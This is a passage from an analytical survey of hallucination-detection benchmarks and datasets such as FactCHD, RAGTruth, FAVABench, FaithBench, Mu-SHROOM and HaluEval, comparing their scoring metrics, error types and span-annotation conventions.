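The results suggest that the score is the ordinary F1 for NON-FACTUAL answers. Llama-2-7B-chat, a small model from Meta, scored 5.8 without training. An F1 this low would mean that the model rarely flagged an answer as NON-FACTUAL, which is also how Chen and colleagues explain the score. On balanced data, a detector that flags a random 3% of answers would have an F1 of about 5.7. An accuracy of 5.8% is less plausible, because reversing the model's verdicts would then give a detector that was right 94% of the time.

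A detector that labels every answer NON-FACTUAL does much better. It catches every false answer, so its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of answers that are false. If that share is $\pi$, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

which is 66.7% when half of the answers are false. Chen and colleagues describe the classes as balanced but give no counts. With 45% false answers the figure would be 62.1%, and with 55% it would be 71.0%.

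### Scoring the explanation

A detector can classify an answer correctly but explain it wrongly. One answer labeled FACTUAL is about a series with the actor Rick Yune that was cancelled on December 12. A version of Alpaca trained on FactCHD classified the answer correctly, but its explanation said the series was *The Blacklist*, cancelled in 2014. *The Blacklist* actually ran until 2023.

ExpMatch is meant to catch this kind of failure by comparing the detector's explanation with the evidence chain. It divides each text into a body, which contains the facts, and a head and tail, the standard phrases that state the verdict. The formula is

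$$\text{ExpMatch} = 0.7 \times S_{\text{body}} + 0.3 \times S_{\text{head-tail}}$$

$S_{\text{body}}$ is an F1 score for the words the two bodies share, in any order. $S_{\text{head-tail}}$ is ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. An output without a verdict gets zero.

Suppose the evidence chain for the Pyrenees answer has the body "The Alps are 1,200 kilometres long and the Pyrenees 491 kilometres" and the verdict "The answer is incorrect". Two detectors explain their verdicts as follows:

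| Body | Verdict | $S_{\text{body}}$ | $S_{\text{head-tail}}$ | ExpMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Alps are 491 kilometres long and the Pyrenees 1,200 kilometres | The answer is correct | 1.00 | 0.75 | 92.5 |
| The Alpine range is more than twice the length of the Pyrenean one | The answer is wrong | 0.17 | 0.75 | 34.2 |

The first detector swaps the two lengths and reaches the wrong verdict, but it uses all eleven words of the reference body, and three of the four words in its verdict also match. The second detector is right about everything but shares only the word "the" with the reference body, so its score is much lower.

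The published results show the same weakness. Without task-specific training or examples, Llama-2-7B-chat had the lowest verdict score of the five models tested (5.8) but the highest explanation score (29.4). GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, scored 52.8 for verdicts and 24.0 for explanations.

On comparison questions, adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered the verdict score of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, from 25.5 to 8.5 but raised its explanation score from 16.1 to 48.5. The examples seem to have taught the model what an explanation should sound like without improving its ability to compare things.

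### The results of 2023

The table gives FactCls for some of the detectors that Chen and colleagues tested, with ExpMatch in the last column. "Trained" means fine-tuned on the FactCHD training set.

| Detector | Vanilla | Multi-hop | Comparison | Set operation | Overall | ExpMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 55.1 | 59.5 | 16.7 | 55.5 | 52.8 | 24.0 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples | 62.0 | 65.7 | 32.2 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 42.0 |
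| GPT-3.5 with a search engine | 69.7 | 69.9 | 44.1 | 74.2 | 68.6 | 42.4 |
| Vicuna-7B, trained | 73.5 | 64.7 | 67.3 | 50.4 | 69.6 | 55.0 |
| Alpaca-7B, trained | 73.1 | 63.3 | 69.9 | 68.2 | 70.7 | 55.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, trained | 77.4 | 67.7 | 62.3 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 53.7 |
| Truth-Triangulator | 81.0 | 75.0 | 66.3 | 80.9 | 78.2 | 52.5 |

These models are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. They are also less impressive than they look. If the classes are balanced, always answering NON-FACTUAL would beat every model that was neither trained on FactCHD nor given a search engine. It would come within 2 points of GPT-3.5 with a search engine and within 8 points of the best 7B model trained on FactCHD.

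A detector with an F1 below 66.7 can still have some skill. On balanced data, one that catches 40% of the false answers and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones is right 65% of the time, but its F1 is only 53.3. Chen and colleagues describe GPT-3.5's 52.8 as slightly above chance, which is true if chance means flipping a coin for each answer. Without separate figures for precision and recall, one can't tell whether GPT-3.5 was nearly guessing or just flagged too few answers.

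Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters clearly helped models that had not been trained on the dataset, but made little difference to those that had. The trained models may have learned more about facts, or they may have learned patterns specific to this dataset. For instance, negated claims like the one about the Renaissance might be false more often than others.

Truth-Triangulator, which gave the final verdict on Afonso II, combines GPT-3.5, equipped with a search engine, with the trained Llama 2 model. Another ChatGPT model, fine-tuned on just over ten examples, takes both verdicts and their evidence and outputs the final verdict. Truth-Triangulator scored 3.5 points higher than the trained Llama 2 model alone. On comparison questions it scored 66.3, below the trained Alpaca model and almost exactly what always answering NON-FACTUAL would score.

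### Missing knowledge and missing reasoning

A detector may miss a false answer because it lacks the relevant facts or can't use them properly. Chen and colleagues investigated this by changing the input to the trained Alpaca model. They added the facts behind each item in one experiment and removed the question in another. The table gives FactCls scores, rounded to whole numbers.

| Input | Vanilla | Multi-hop | Comparison | Set operation |
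|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 73 | 63 | 70 | 68 |
| Question, answer and underlying facts | 83 | 96 | 70 | 88 |
| Answer only | 39 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

Supplying the underlying facts raised the overall score from 70.7 to about 84, while passages retrieved from Wikipedia had raised it by only 0.7 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that their retrieval method, which picked two paragraphs by matching words, sometimes found poor evidence, and they note that Wikipedia covers only some of the subjects in the dataset.

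The jump on multi-hop questions, from 63 to 96, suggests that the model could follow a chain of facts and mostly lacked the facts themselves. But some of these questions may have no definite answer without the underlying facts. One example in the prompts asks how many children the head of government had in the country where the distributor of the film *The Killer Inside Me* is located. The expected chain leads from Warner Bros. to the United States and then to John F. Kennedy, who has four children in the knowledge graph, but the question doesn't indicate which president it means.

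Another example concerns the language code for the English used in the American series *Land of the Lost*. The answer "en-GB" is labeled NON-FACTUAL because the graph links English to Australian English, whose code is "en-AU". Even a well-informed detector would have no basis for predicting that link. Providing the underlying facts reveals which links the question writer followed, so part of the gain on multi-hop questions could come from removing this ambiguity.

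Supplying the facts made practically no difference on comparison questions. A detector that has both heights only needs to recognise that 189 centimetres is more than 183, so the remaining errors look like failures of reasoning. The answers may also have already included the heights. The prompt's example of a false answer states that Chris Paul is taller than Roosevelt, then gives both heights correctly. A detector can find this contradiction without any other information about either man. If ChatGPT copied this form in many of the comparison items, supplying the heights again added no new information.

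Removing the question lowered the overall score by about 40 points, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that a detector needs the complete exchange. This is clearly true for set operations, because nobody can check a statement that certain films "meet the given criteria" without knowing the criteria. But the claim about the Renaissance and the example answers about Yao Ming's wife and Roosevelt's height make sense without the question.

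Missing information also can't easily explain scores of 9 or 10. A detector that has learned only that half of all answers are false could flag half of them at random, which gives an F1 of about 50 on balanced data. The Alpaca model must have flagged very few answers. A mismatch between the formats of its training and test data could have caused this, in which case we can learn little from the experiment about the value of the question.

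### Claim checking and segment labels

FEVER, the largest influence on the vanilla pattern, is a 2018 dataset for checking claims against Wikipedia. Each record in *FEVER DATA*, a copy on Hugging Face, contains a claim, a label and the evidence sentences. For instance, the claim that the actress Gabrielle Union was in a movie has the label SUPPORTS, and its evidence is a sentence that names three of her films.

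FEVER also has a third label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. FactCHD drops this label, so every answer is labeled either true or false. This simplifies scoring, but a detector in ordinary use will encounter many statements that nobody can prove or disprove, and FactCHD doesn't test how it would handle them.

Chen and colleagues argue that older fact-checking datasets don't suit language models because they contain isolated claims, while people ask models questions. That is a fair reason to build a new dataset, but the vanilla pattern differs from FEVER mostly by putting a question before an existing claim and removing the evidence.

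FELM, a benchmark from 2023, marks factual errors in segments of a response, as *HuDEx* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes, while FactCHD gives one verdict for the whole response. The difference matters little for the one-sentence answers typical of FactCHD's examples, but it matters a good deal for the long answers chatbots now give.

### Later scores and newer benchmarks

Lee and colleagues also tested newer models on FactCHD, using accuracy instead of F1. GPT-4o judged 61.2% of the answers correctly and Llama 3 70B judged 59.4% correctly. Always giving the same verdict would score 50% on balanced data. A Llama 3.1 model with only 8 billion parameters reached 70.3% after training on FactCHD and two other datasets, including HaluEval, whose errors are mostly inserted.

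The small model's advantage did not always carry over to data it had not trained on. It beat GPT-4o by 16 points at finding errors in summaries, but on ChatGPT's answers to real users' questions it scored 72.6%, below GPT-4o's 78.0%. Training on FactCHD-like data may therefore help less with the errors people encounter in real use.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *HAD*, trained detectors on about 90,000 examples, most of them with errors inserted by GPT-4o. They report state-of-the-art results on FactCHD without using its training data. They also built a test set, HADTest, with 1,124 hallucinated and 1,124 clean outputs. In one example, a list of pre-trained language models includes TF-IDF, which is a way of weighting words, not a model.

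FactCHD's annotators discarded less than 4% of its test items. Two annotators checked each candidate for the hallucinated half of HADTest, and only 66% passed. Xu and colleagues edited many of the others until they met the criteria. The two checks used different rules, but the difference in results casts some doubt on whether almost everything ChatGPT wrote for FactCHD was sound.

The 14-billion-parameter detector that Xu and colleagues trained had the most trouble with facts about the world on HADTest. Overall, it distinguished hallucinated from clean outputs 89.1% of the time. When it also had to identify the type of error, its F1 was 35.9 for wrongly recalled facts and 26.9 for facts that a model had confused or misinterpreted. It often classified outputs with these errors as free of hallucination. Xu and colleagues attributed this mainly to a lack of background knowledge.

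Recent models do better. In October 2026, Liu, Xue and colleagues tested six models on 1,621 items from HADTest and FAVABench, a dataset of ChatGPT and Llama responses in which people marked the errors. The models classified whether each response contradicted facts about the world, without a source text. OpenAI's gpt-6-sol had the highest balanced accuracy, 81.6%. The best decision model reached 78.9%; these models are cheaper and return only a verdict with a probability.

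The published scores imply that gpt-6-sol caught about 79% of the contradictions and wrongly flagged about 16% of the other responses. Because only 21% of the responses contain a contradiction, these rates give an F1 of about 66 for that class. Flagging every response would achieve about the same F1 on balanced data, but only 35 here. Some of the false alarms may be reasonable, because this test counted a response with no factual contradiction as clean even if it contained another kind of hallucination.

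Both the 2025 and the 2026 results suggest that a false detail about something real is hard to detect. On HADTest, all six models scored 12 to 18 points higher at detecting fabricated facts than at detecting contradicted ones. Even a model with little knowledge of a subject may be able to detect a made-up person or institution, whereas a wrong date is hard to distinguish from a right one. On FAVABench, however, Liu, Xue and colleagues found no consistent difference, so the gap on HADTest could be due to how GPT-4o inserted the errors.

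Other recent detectors look up facts. *JointCQ* (2025) describes a system that extracts claims from an answer and writes a search query for each. The system correctly classified 74.2% of the answers in ANAH, a dataset in English and Chinese, and 80.6% of those in HalluQA. These figures aren't comparable with the FactCHD scores because the datasets use different answers and classes.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) uses a knowledge graph, as FactCHD does, but tests the model that answers the questions. A program turns each fact in the graph into a sentence, and a small Llama model decides whether the answer states the fact, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. This separates errors from omissions, which a two-way verdict can't do. But a check based on a list of facts will miss false statements about anything not on the list.

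The ReFact dataset contains 1,001 fairly long texts with hidden false facts and marks the position of each error. Students at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam checked every text. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) tried to find the false spans with small classifiers that read a language model's internal states. The classifiers reached up to 96% accuracy but did not locate the spans precisely, probably because so few words in each text are false.

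## Spans marked by people in text that models wrote

In the six datasets described here, models made the errors while translating, summarising or answering questions, and people marked which words were wrong. By contrast, researchers had a model insert most of the errors in HaDes and FactCHD on purpose. For HalluEntity, one of the six, GPT-4o produced the first labels and people corrected them. The six datasets differ in what they treat as an error and in how much of the surrounding text they include in it, so the same response could get quite different labels in each.

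### Older translations and summaries

*Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, 2020) presents an early dataset of this kind, made up of summaries and translations. For the summaries, the team reused the marks that Maynez and colleagues had collected on four systems' one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, and labeled each token by majority vote. For the translations, two systems translated 250 Chinese sentences into English. The team took these sentences from patents and texts about COVID-19 because translation systems are especially prone to hallucinate on kinds of text they have seen little of.

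Three bilingual annotators saw the Chinese sentence, a correct English translation and the system's output. They marked any words in the output that the source did not support. If they could not understand the output at all, they labelled it incomprehensible, and Zhou and colleagues dropped it, which removed 18 of the 500 outputs. A token counts as hallucinated if at least two of the three annotators marked it. The labels do not distinguish types of error.

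Under the guidelines, annotators should mark the smallest span that an editor could delete or replace to make the translation faithful. In one example, the correct translation is "John likes Mary, but Mary does not like John" and the system wrote "John likes Mary, and Mary likes John", so annotators should mark "and" and the second "likes". This is debatable, since replacing only the second "likes" would already get the facts right.

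Missing words are hard to mark under such a rule. If a system turns "this is not a book" into "this is a book", the error is the missing "not", and none of the remaining words looks wrong. Zhou and colleagues treat "this is" as the minimal span in that case.

They also told annotators not to be "harsh". For example, a missing capital letter does not count as a hallucination, and neither does "My breast hurt badly today" where the correct translation has "chest", since the Chinese word can mean either.

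### RAGTruth: answers from source documents

RAGTruth is much larger. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 prompts to six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2), which makes 17,790 responses. Every prompt includes the source material the model should use:

- 989 prompts are everyday questions, each with three retrieved passages.
- 1,033 ask for an overview of a restaurant or nightlife business, based on a structured record and up to three customer reviews from the website Yelp.
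- 943 ask for a summary of a news article.

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field and earned $25 an hour. They saw the source and all six responses on one page. They marked the spans that contained hallucinated information and gave each span one of four types. Two annotators labelled each response independently, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. The paper gives no rule for how long a span should be.

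The types differ in whether a span conflicts with the source or adds baseless information, and in whether it does so evidently or subtly. The examples below are shortened from the paper.

| Type | Source | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | Most of the 500 injured people went to Kathmandu by road | A team "airlifted" them |
| Subtle conflict | It is hard to get a table because the place is always crowded | The restaurant is in a crowded area |
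| Evident baseless information | The restaurant offers takeout | It offers takeout and delivery |
| Subtle baseless information | The happy hour is "amazing" | The happy hour is daily from 4 pm to 7 pm |

Evident and subtle baseless information are hard to tell apart in the last two rows. Niu and colleagues define the evident kind as made-up detail and the subtle kind as inferred details or sentiments. Opening times that appear nowhere in the source seem to fit the evident kind better, but they are an example of the subtle kind.

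Some labels depend on a convention about empty fields. A business record may contain "null" for, say, outdoor seating, meaning that it is unknown whether there is any. Models often treat this as "no". Niu and colleagues count that as a hallucination, because the records can express a real "no" in other ways, and they flag such spans as "due_to_null". The flag applies to 1,642 of the 14,289 spans in the dataset. In GPT-4's business overviews it applies to 209 of 354, so accepting "no" as a fair reading of an empty field would remove more than half of GPT-4's errors on that task.

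Niu and colleagues reserved 2,700 RAGTruth responses for testing, which leaves about 15,000 for training detectors. Researchers still use the dataset, though the models that wrote its responses date from 2023. *LUMINA* (2025) tests detectors on an extended version with responses from Llama 3 8B. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses RAGTruth but scores only whole answers, so it doesn't use the marked spans.

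### FAVABench: six types of error in open answers

To build FAVABench, Mishra, Asai and colleagues (*Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, 2024) collected 200 prompts, such as a question about when Samsung was founded, and had ChatGPT and two sizes of Llama 2 answer them from memory. Twenty students each annotated 60 of the 600 responses, so every response has two annotators. The paper also refers to about 1,000 annotated responses, apparently a loose count of the 1,200 annotations.

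The annotators checked each response against a Wikipedia article or the first page of Google results. For every error they chose a type from a menu and highlighted the text. The paper illustrates the six types with statements about the footballer Lionel Messi:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Entity | Messi was born on June 12 (it was June 24) |
| Relation | Messi "acquired" the club PSG (PSG acquired him) |
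| Contradictory sentence | Messi was never captain of Argentina |
| Invented | Messi is famous for his "airplane kick" |
| Subjective | Messi is the best player in the world |
| Unverifiable | Messi enjoys singing for his family in his free time |

The type of error largely determines the length of the span. Entity and relation errors usually cover one to three words, and the annotator also writes a correction. The other four types can cover a whole sentence. But the types are not always easy to separate. A contradictory sentence is supposed to be one that no small edit can fix, but removing "never" would fix the example about the captaincy, so an annotator could mark one word as a relation error instead of marking the entire sentence.

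Invented and unverifiable statements are also hard to tell apart. In a response that lists cricket grounds in Afghanistan, the annotation marks "Mis Ainak Cricket Ground, Logar" as invented. That label requires evidence that no such ground exists. A search that finds nothing about a small provincial ground would fit the unverifiable type just as well. For unverifiable statements, the instructions require annotators to give the addresses of the ten pages they searched.

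The paper gives two conflicting breakdowns of errors by type. In the main text, entity errors make up 48.3% of all errors. In the appendix, they make up 28.4%, and unverifiable statements are the largest group at 40.3%. One breakdown may describe a different version of the data, but someone would need to recount the errors in the dataset to establish which type is most common.

Mishra and colleagues considered span boundaries too subjective for automatic scoring, so they tested only whether a detector found the right type of error in the right sentence.

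### FaithBench: errors that may not matter

In RAGTruth and FAVABench, every marked span counts as an error, even if some users wouldn't mind it. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) added two milder classes. Ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, wrote the summaries of short passages in its dataset. The 2024 version has 660 summaries of 66 passages, and a later version, described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), has 750 summaries of 75 passages.

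The annotators, who were graduate students and machine learning engineers, selected any text in a summary that the passage did not support. They gave each selection a class and a reason, and linked it to the relevant part of the passage where possible. The instructions warned them not to confuse "faithful" with "factual".

There are three classes:

- Questionable: people could reasonably disagree. The passage has a train 2 hours and 45 minutes late, and the summary has it "almost 3 hours" late.
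- Benign: the addition is clearly not in the passage, but common knowledge or sensible reasoning supports it. The passage mentions President Biden, and the summary calls him Joe Biden.
- Unwanted: a clear hallucination that is not benign. It can contradict the passage (intrinsic) or add something unsupported (extrinsic).

One of the longer examples shows that the benign class is difficult to apply. A passage reports 77,984 confirmed cases as of 22 February 2020, in every province of China and more than two dozen other countries. The summary calls them cases of "the disease". This is labelled unwanted and extrinsic because the passage never mentions a disease. But almost any reader would recognise the COVID-19 outbreak, so the addition looks benign by the definitions above. In another example, a summary calls *Finding Dory* a film although the passage doesn't, and that addition is labelled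 benign.

When Bao and colleagues test detectors, they count a summary as hallucinated if its worst span is questionable or unwanted. A summary with only benign additions counts as clean.

To build FaithBench, Bao and colleagues ran five popular detectors on a large collection of summaries and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of a passage's ten summaries. They later removed passages about European sports, which the annotators didn't know enough about, and passages with stray captions or advertisements. Some of the passages came from a collection that deliberately includes misleading text. One puts a sentence about a song called "Hourglass" next to a sentence about a James Taylor album of the same name, and GPT-4o mistakenly reported that the song was on the album. As with HaDes, the selection removes easy cases, so both the models and the detectors look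 worse on FaithBench than they would on ordinary summaries.

### Mu-SHROOM: fourteen languages and a record of disagreement

Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025) describe Mu-SHROOM, a dataset and competition, in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*. It followed SHROOM, an English-only competition held in 2024, whose labels did not show where in an output the error was. Mu-SHROOM's labels mark the spans that contain errors, and the dataset covers 14 languages, including English, Chinese, Basque and Farsi.

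For each language, an organiser who knew it well chose Wikipedia pages and wrote one factual question per page, with a short definite answer such as a name or number. Open-weight models then produced several answers to each question, and the organiser picked one that was fluent and relevant and that seemed to contain a hallucination or something else worth annotating. Ten languages have about 200 questions each and the other four about 100, totalling roughly 2,400 answers from 38 models. The answers are natural model output, but because of how they were picked, they contain more errors than a random selection would.

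At least three annotators saw each question, its answer and the Wikipedia page. They highlighted the fewest characters that someone would have to edit or delete to correct the answer. The guidelines advised them to be conservative and to prefer content words to function words. The annotators could consult other Wikipedia articles but no other sources.

This instruction doesn't quite match how Vázquez and colleagues define a hallucination, which is content that the reference does not support. Suppose an answer contains a true detail that Wikipedia doesn't mention. The detail is a hallucination by that definition, but the answer is correct, so nothing needs editing.

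*Span-Level Hallucination Detection for LLM-Generated Answers* (2025) includes a record from the dataset in which a model was asked what Petra van Staveren won a gold medal for. The model misspelt her surname as "Stoveren" and credited her with silver at the 2008 Olympics in "Beijing, China". Van Staveren, a Dutch swimmer, won gold in Los Angeles in 1984. An annotator who follows the instruction should therefore mark "silver", "2008" and "Beijing, China". The misspelt surname is less clear. Correcting it takes one letter, but some annotators might regard it as a typing error rather than a false statement.

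Mu-SHROOM preserves disagreement between annotators. Each character has a soft label, which is the share of annotators who marked it, and a hard label, which is positive if more than half of them did. If one of three annotators marks the "o" in "Stoveren", the letter gets a soft label of 1/3 and a negative hard label. The competition had a separate measure for each kind of label.

Annotators working in Basque also had to deal with a lot of bad grammar. The organisers checked 100 outputs in each of nine languages and found 68 fluency errors and 46 factual errors in Basque. Factual errors were far more common in the other eight languages.

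During the three-week competition, 43 teams made 2,618 submissions. The teams reported that about 37% of the submissions relied on prompting a language model. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) came first in five languages with a system that retrieves relevant text, uses it to identify the false facts in the answer, and then finds the words that express them. The CCNU team, which won in Hindi, imitated a group of annotators by giving several language-model agents different expertise and sources. Many other teams also combined several judgements, which is sensible when the labels come from a vote.

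### HalluEntity: from checked facts back to words

The annotators of the datasets above read a response and marked the words that were wrong. HalluEntity starts from separate facts instead. It builds on *FActScore* (2023), a method for measuring how much of a long text is true. The method divides the text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every fact against a knowledge source such as Wikipedia. The score of a text $y$ is the share of its facts that have support:

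$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,a \text{ is supported by } C\,]$$

Here $A_y$ is the set of atomic facts in the text, $C$ is the knowledge source, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a supported fact and 0 otherwise. A model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. This measures precision but not recall, so a model can score well by stating few facts or declining difficult prompts. *OpenFActScore* (2025) lists assumptions behind the method, including that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact and that all facts are equally important, so a wrong nationality lowers the score as much as a wrong film title.

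A FActScore verdict doesn't identify which words in the original text are wrong. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025) tried to identify them in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* They took 183 ChatGPT responses to requests for a person's biography, along with the existing atomic facts and verdicts, and removed the refusals, which left 157 biographies. GPT-4o then divided each biography into short units and used the facts to label each unit true or false, and the researchers checked and corrected its output.

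The sentence "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia" contains a true atomic fact about the date and a false one about the place. The two facts have the same structure, so GPT-4o compares them and labels the parts that differ, marking "March 9, 1941" as true and "Ramos Mejia" as false. Words that the facts share, such as "was born", count as true. If no other fact has a similar structure, the most informative units get the fact's label and the rest of the sentence counts as true.

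The result is 18,785 units averaging 1.63 words each. Yeh and colleagues call them entities, but they include commas and words like "and".

The mapping works well when a fact is false because of one name. It can fail in other cases:

- The wrong word may be a verb. If a biography has a player leaving a club that he actually joined, the atomic fact is false because of "leaving". The most informative unit is probably the club's name, which is correct.
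- Two correct names can be in the wrong combination. One biography in the prompt has an actor playing Joe Kelly on *General Hospital* and Ben Gibson on *Knots Landing*. Had ChatGPT swapped the shows, both facts would be false, but it would be unclear whether to mark the characters, the shows or all four names.
- A unit can be only partly wrong. Another example in the prompt labels the whole of "November 21, 1942" false. If the day is the only mistake, the month and year are false alarms in the labels.
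- A false label doesn't always mean that the statement is false. The original verdicts had a third class, "irrelevant", for facts unrelated to the person, and Yeh and colleagues merged it with the unsupported ones. It covered 8.3% of the facts. "Unsupported" itself means only that the person's Wikipedia page doesn't back the claim.

GPT-4o also has to copy the biography accurately, or the labels no longer line up with the text. The two worked examples in its prompt both contain copying errors. One leaves out the word "She" and the other adds an "in". The manual check should have caught many such problems, but the paper doesn't report how many labels the check changed.

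### What each dataset counts as an error

The table sets the six datasets side by side.

| Dataset | Model output | Size | Checked against | Classes | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | News summaries, translations | About 2,500 outputs, six systems | Source text | Hallucinated or not | Smallest that repairs the text |
| RAGTruth | Answers, business overviews, news summaries | 17,790 responses, six models | Source text | Four types | No stated rule |
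| FAVABench | Open answers | 600 responses, three models | Web pages | Six types | A few words or a whole statement, depending on type |
| FaithBench | Summaries | 660 (later 750), ten models | Source text | Questionable, benign, unwanted | No stated rule |
| Mu-SHROOM | Short answers in 14 languages | About 2,400, 38 models | Wikipedia | Share of annotators who marked each character | Fewest characters |
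| HalluEntity | Biographies | 157, one model | The person's Wikipedia page | True or false | Names, dates and other short units |

Almost every benchmark in the table has a different treatment for a correct detail that the source doesn't contain. When a summary correctly added the year 2016 to an undated election, Maynez and colleagues marked the year as a hallucination, and Zhou and colleagues reused their labels. In RAGTruth, it would also be a hallucination, with a flag to show that it may be true. FaithBench would class it as benign and count flagging it as a detector error. In FAVABench, it would not be an error, since a web search confirms the year. The Mu-SHROOM instruction would give an annotator no reason to edit it. In HalluEntity, the label would depend on whether one particular Wikipedia page mentioned the election.

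The benchmarks also differ in how they treat opinions. In a FAVABench response about airlines, annotators marked as "subjective" the statement that JetBlue is generally regarded as the most luxurious airline within the continental United States. Annotators for FaithBench and RAGTruth would not mark the same opinion in a summary that faithfully repeated it from the source article.

Some of this detail disappears when researchers merge the datasets. For SHAM-Bench, Huang and Lane reduced all the classes to hallucinated or not. One detector can then run on all the data, but it has to satisfy several definitions of hallucination with no indication of which one applies.

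### How wide a span should be

Annotators can agree that a sentence is wrong and still mark different words. In the RAGTruth example about ultrasounds, the model gave the range for good pictures (20 to 32 weeks) as the range for the best pictures, which is 24 to 30 weeks. The annotation marks the entire phrase "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures".

Under a minimal-span rule, the annotator would look for the smallest repair, but at least two qualify. The annotator could change the numbers to 24 and 30 or change "the best" to "good", and either repair affects two words.

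| Rule | between | 20 | and | 32 | weeks | of | pregnancy | for | the | best | pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole phrase | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimal, new numbers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal, weaker claim | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A detector that flags only the two numbers has found the error, but scored against the whole phrase it has a precision of 1, a recall of 2/11 and an F1 of 0.31. A detector that flags the whole phrase gets the same F1 against either minimal label, with precision and recall reversed. The two minimal labels share no words, so a detector that matched one would have an F1 of 0 against the other. Counting characters, as Mu-SHROOM does, at least breaks the tie between them, because the two numbers are shorter than "the best".

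The wide label in this example is not unusual for RAGTruth. Its spans average roughly 5 words in the business overviews, 10 in the summaries and 14 in the answers to questions. These estimates combine the number of spans per task, reported by Niu and colleagues, with the average number of marked words per response in the test set, reported by Huang and Lane. The units in HalluEntity average less than two words.

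The better convention depends on the purpose. A narrow span helps an editor because it points to the words that need changing. A reader deciding what to trust may prefer to see the whole claim marked, since a highlighted "20" means little without the rest of the phrase. A wide span also means annotators don't have to choose between two equally small repairs.

Soft labels partly solve this problem. If two of three annotators marked only the numbers in the ultrasound example and the third marked the whole phrase, the numbers would have a soft label of 1 and the other nine words a soft label of 1/3. A detector could then get credit for assigning the numbers a high probability of being hallucinated and the other words a lower one.

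## Labels and errors produced by language models

Human labels are expensive. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, estimate that labelling the roughly 5,900 responses in the question-answering part of RAGTruth cost around $3,000, or 50 cents each. For their own dataset, PsiloQA, they had GPT-4o mark the errors in about 70,000 answers for $535, or less than a cent each.

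A dataset can be built cheaply in two ways. One is to insert errors on purpose, as HaDes and FactCHD did. A program that swaps a name in a true sentence can record the changed words as the label. The other is to let models answer questions as usual and have a strong model mark the mistakes.

The position of an inserted error is known, but the new words may not be false, and the rest of the text may not be true. When a strong model labels natural output instead, the errors are ones that language models actually make, but the labels depend on how accurately the labelling model identifies them.

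### A model told to write a false answer

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 30,000 hallucinated outputs, split equally among answers to questions, dialogue replies and summaries. For each question, the prompt contains a passage, the correct answer and an instruction to write a plausible but wrong answer. In one of the prompt's examples, the correct answer is U.S. Highway 60, which gives access to Zilpo Road in Kentucky, and the false answer is "U.S. Highway 70".

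ChatGPT wrote two false answers to each question, one from the complete prompt and one after receiving the instructions piece by piece in a conversation, and then chose between them. The selection prompt asks for the "best and correct answer", on the assumption that ChatGPT will pick the more convincing of two wrong answers. But if one of the answers was in fact correct, the same prompt would lead ChatGPT to pick it, and it would enter the dataset as a hallucination. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the data depends on how well ChatGPT follows complex instructions, and that the data still need quality control.

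Some of the hallucinated summaries contain no false statement, because one of the three kinds of error that ChatGPT had to insert is information that is true but doesn't match the article. A detector that looked only for false statements would miss these summaries. When Li and colleagues tested ChatGPT as a detector, it missed 3,868 of roughly 5,000 hallucinated summaries, and 3,106 of those had this kind of error.

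Style could also reveal which answers are false, because people wrote the correct ones, which come from the older HotpotQA dataset, and ChatGPT wrote the false ones. Length may be another clue, since the prompt allows a false answer to be about five words longer than the correct one.

HaluEval also has 5,000 natural ChatGPT responses to general requests, which people labelled. Li and colleagues chose the requests for which three ChatGPT responses differed most, since such disagreement often indicates hallucination. Even so, the labellers found hallucinations in only 977 of the responses (19.5%).

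### Editing true sentences in several languages

Abdaljalil, Kurban and Serpedin (2025), in *HalluVerse25*, started from Wikipedia biographies in English, Arabic and Turkish. GPT-4 extracted five factual sentences from each and inserted an error of a randomly chosen type into every sentence. The three types come from FAVABench:

- Entity: someone born in Ryazan is now from Moscow.
- Relation: the war turned "with Japan" instead of "against Japan".
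- Sentence: *Time* magazine describes the film director Bergman as the first director to discover life on Mars.

Few models would make the last kind of mistake unprompted.

Two native speakers of each language compared the edited sentences with the originals. They labeled each edit with an error type they chose themselves, or with 0 if the edit was ungrammatical or had not introduced an error. The final dataset has 1,310 English, 828 Arabic and 978 Turkish sentences. GPT-4 should have extracted five sentences per biography, which would be 1,620, 1,070 and 1,300, so 19 to 25% of the edits seem to have failed.

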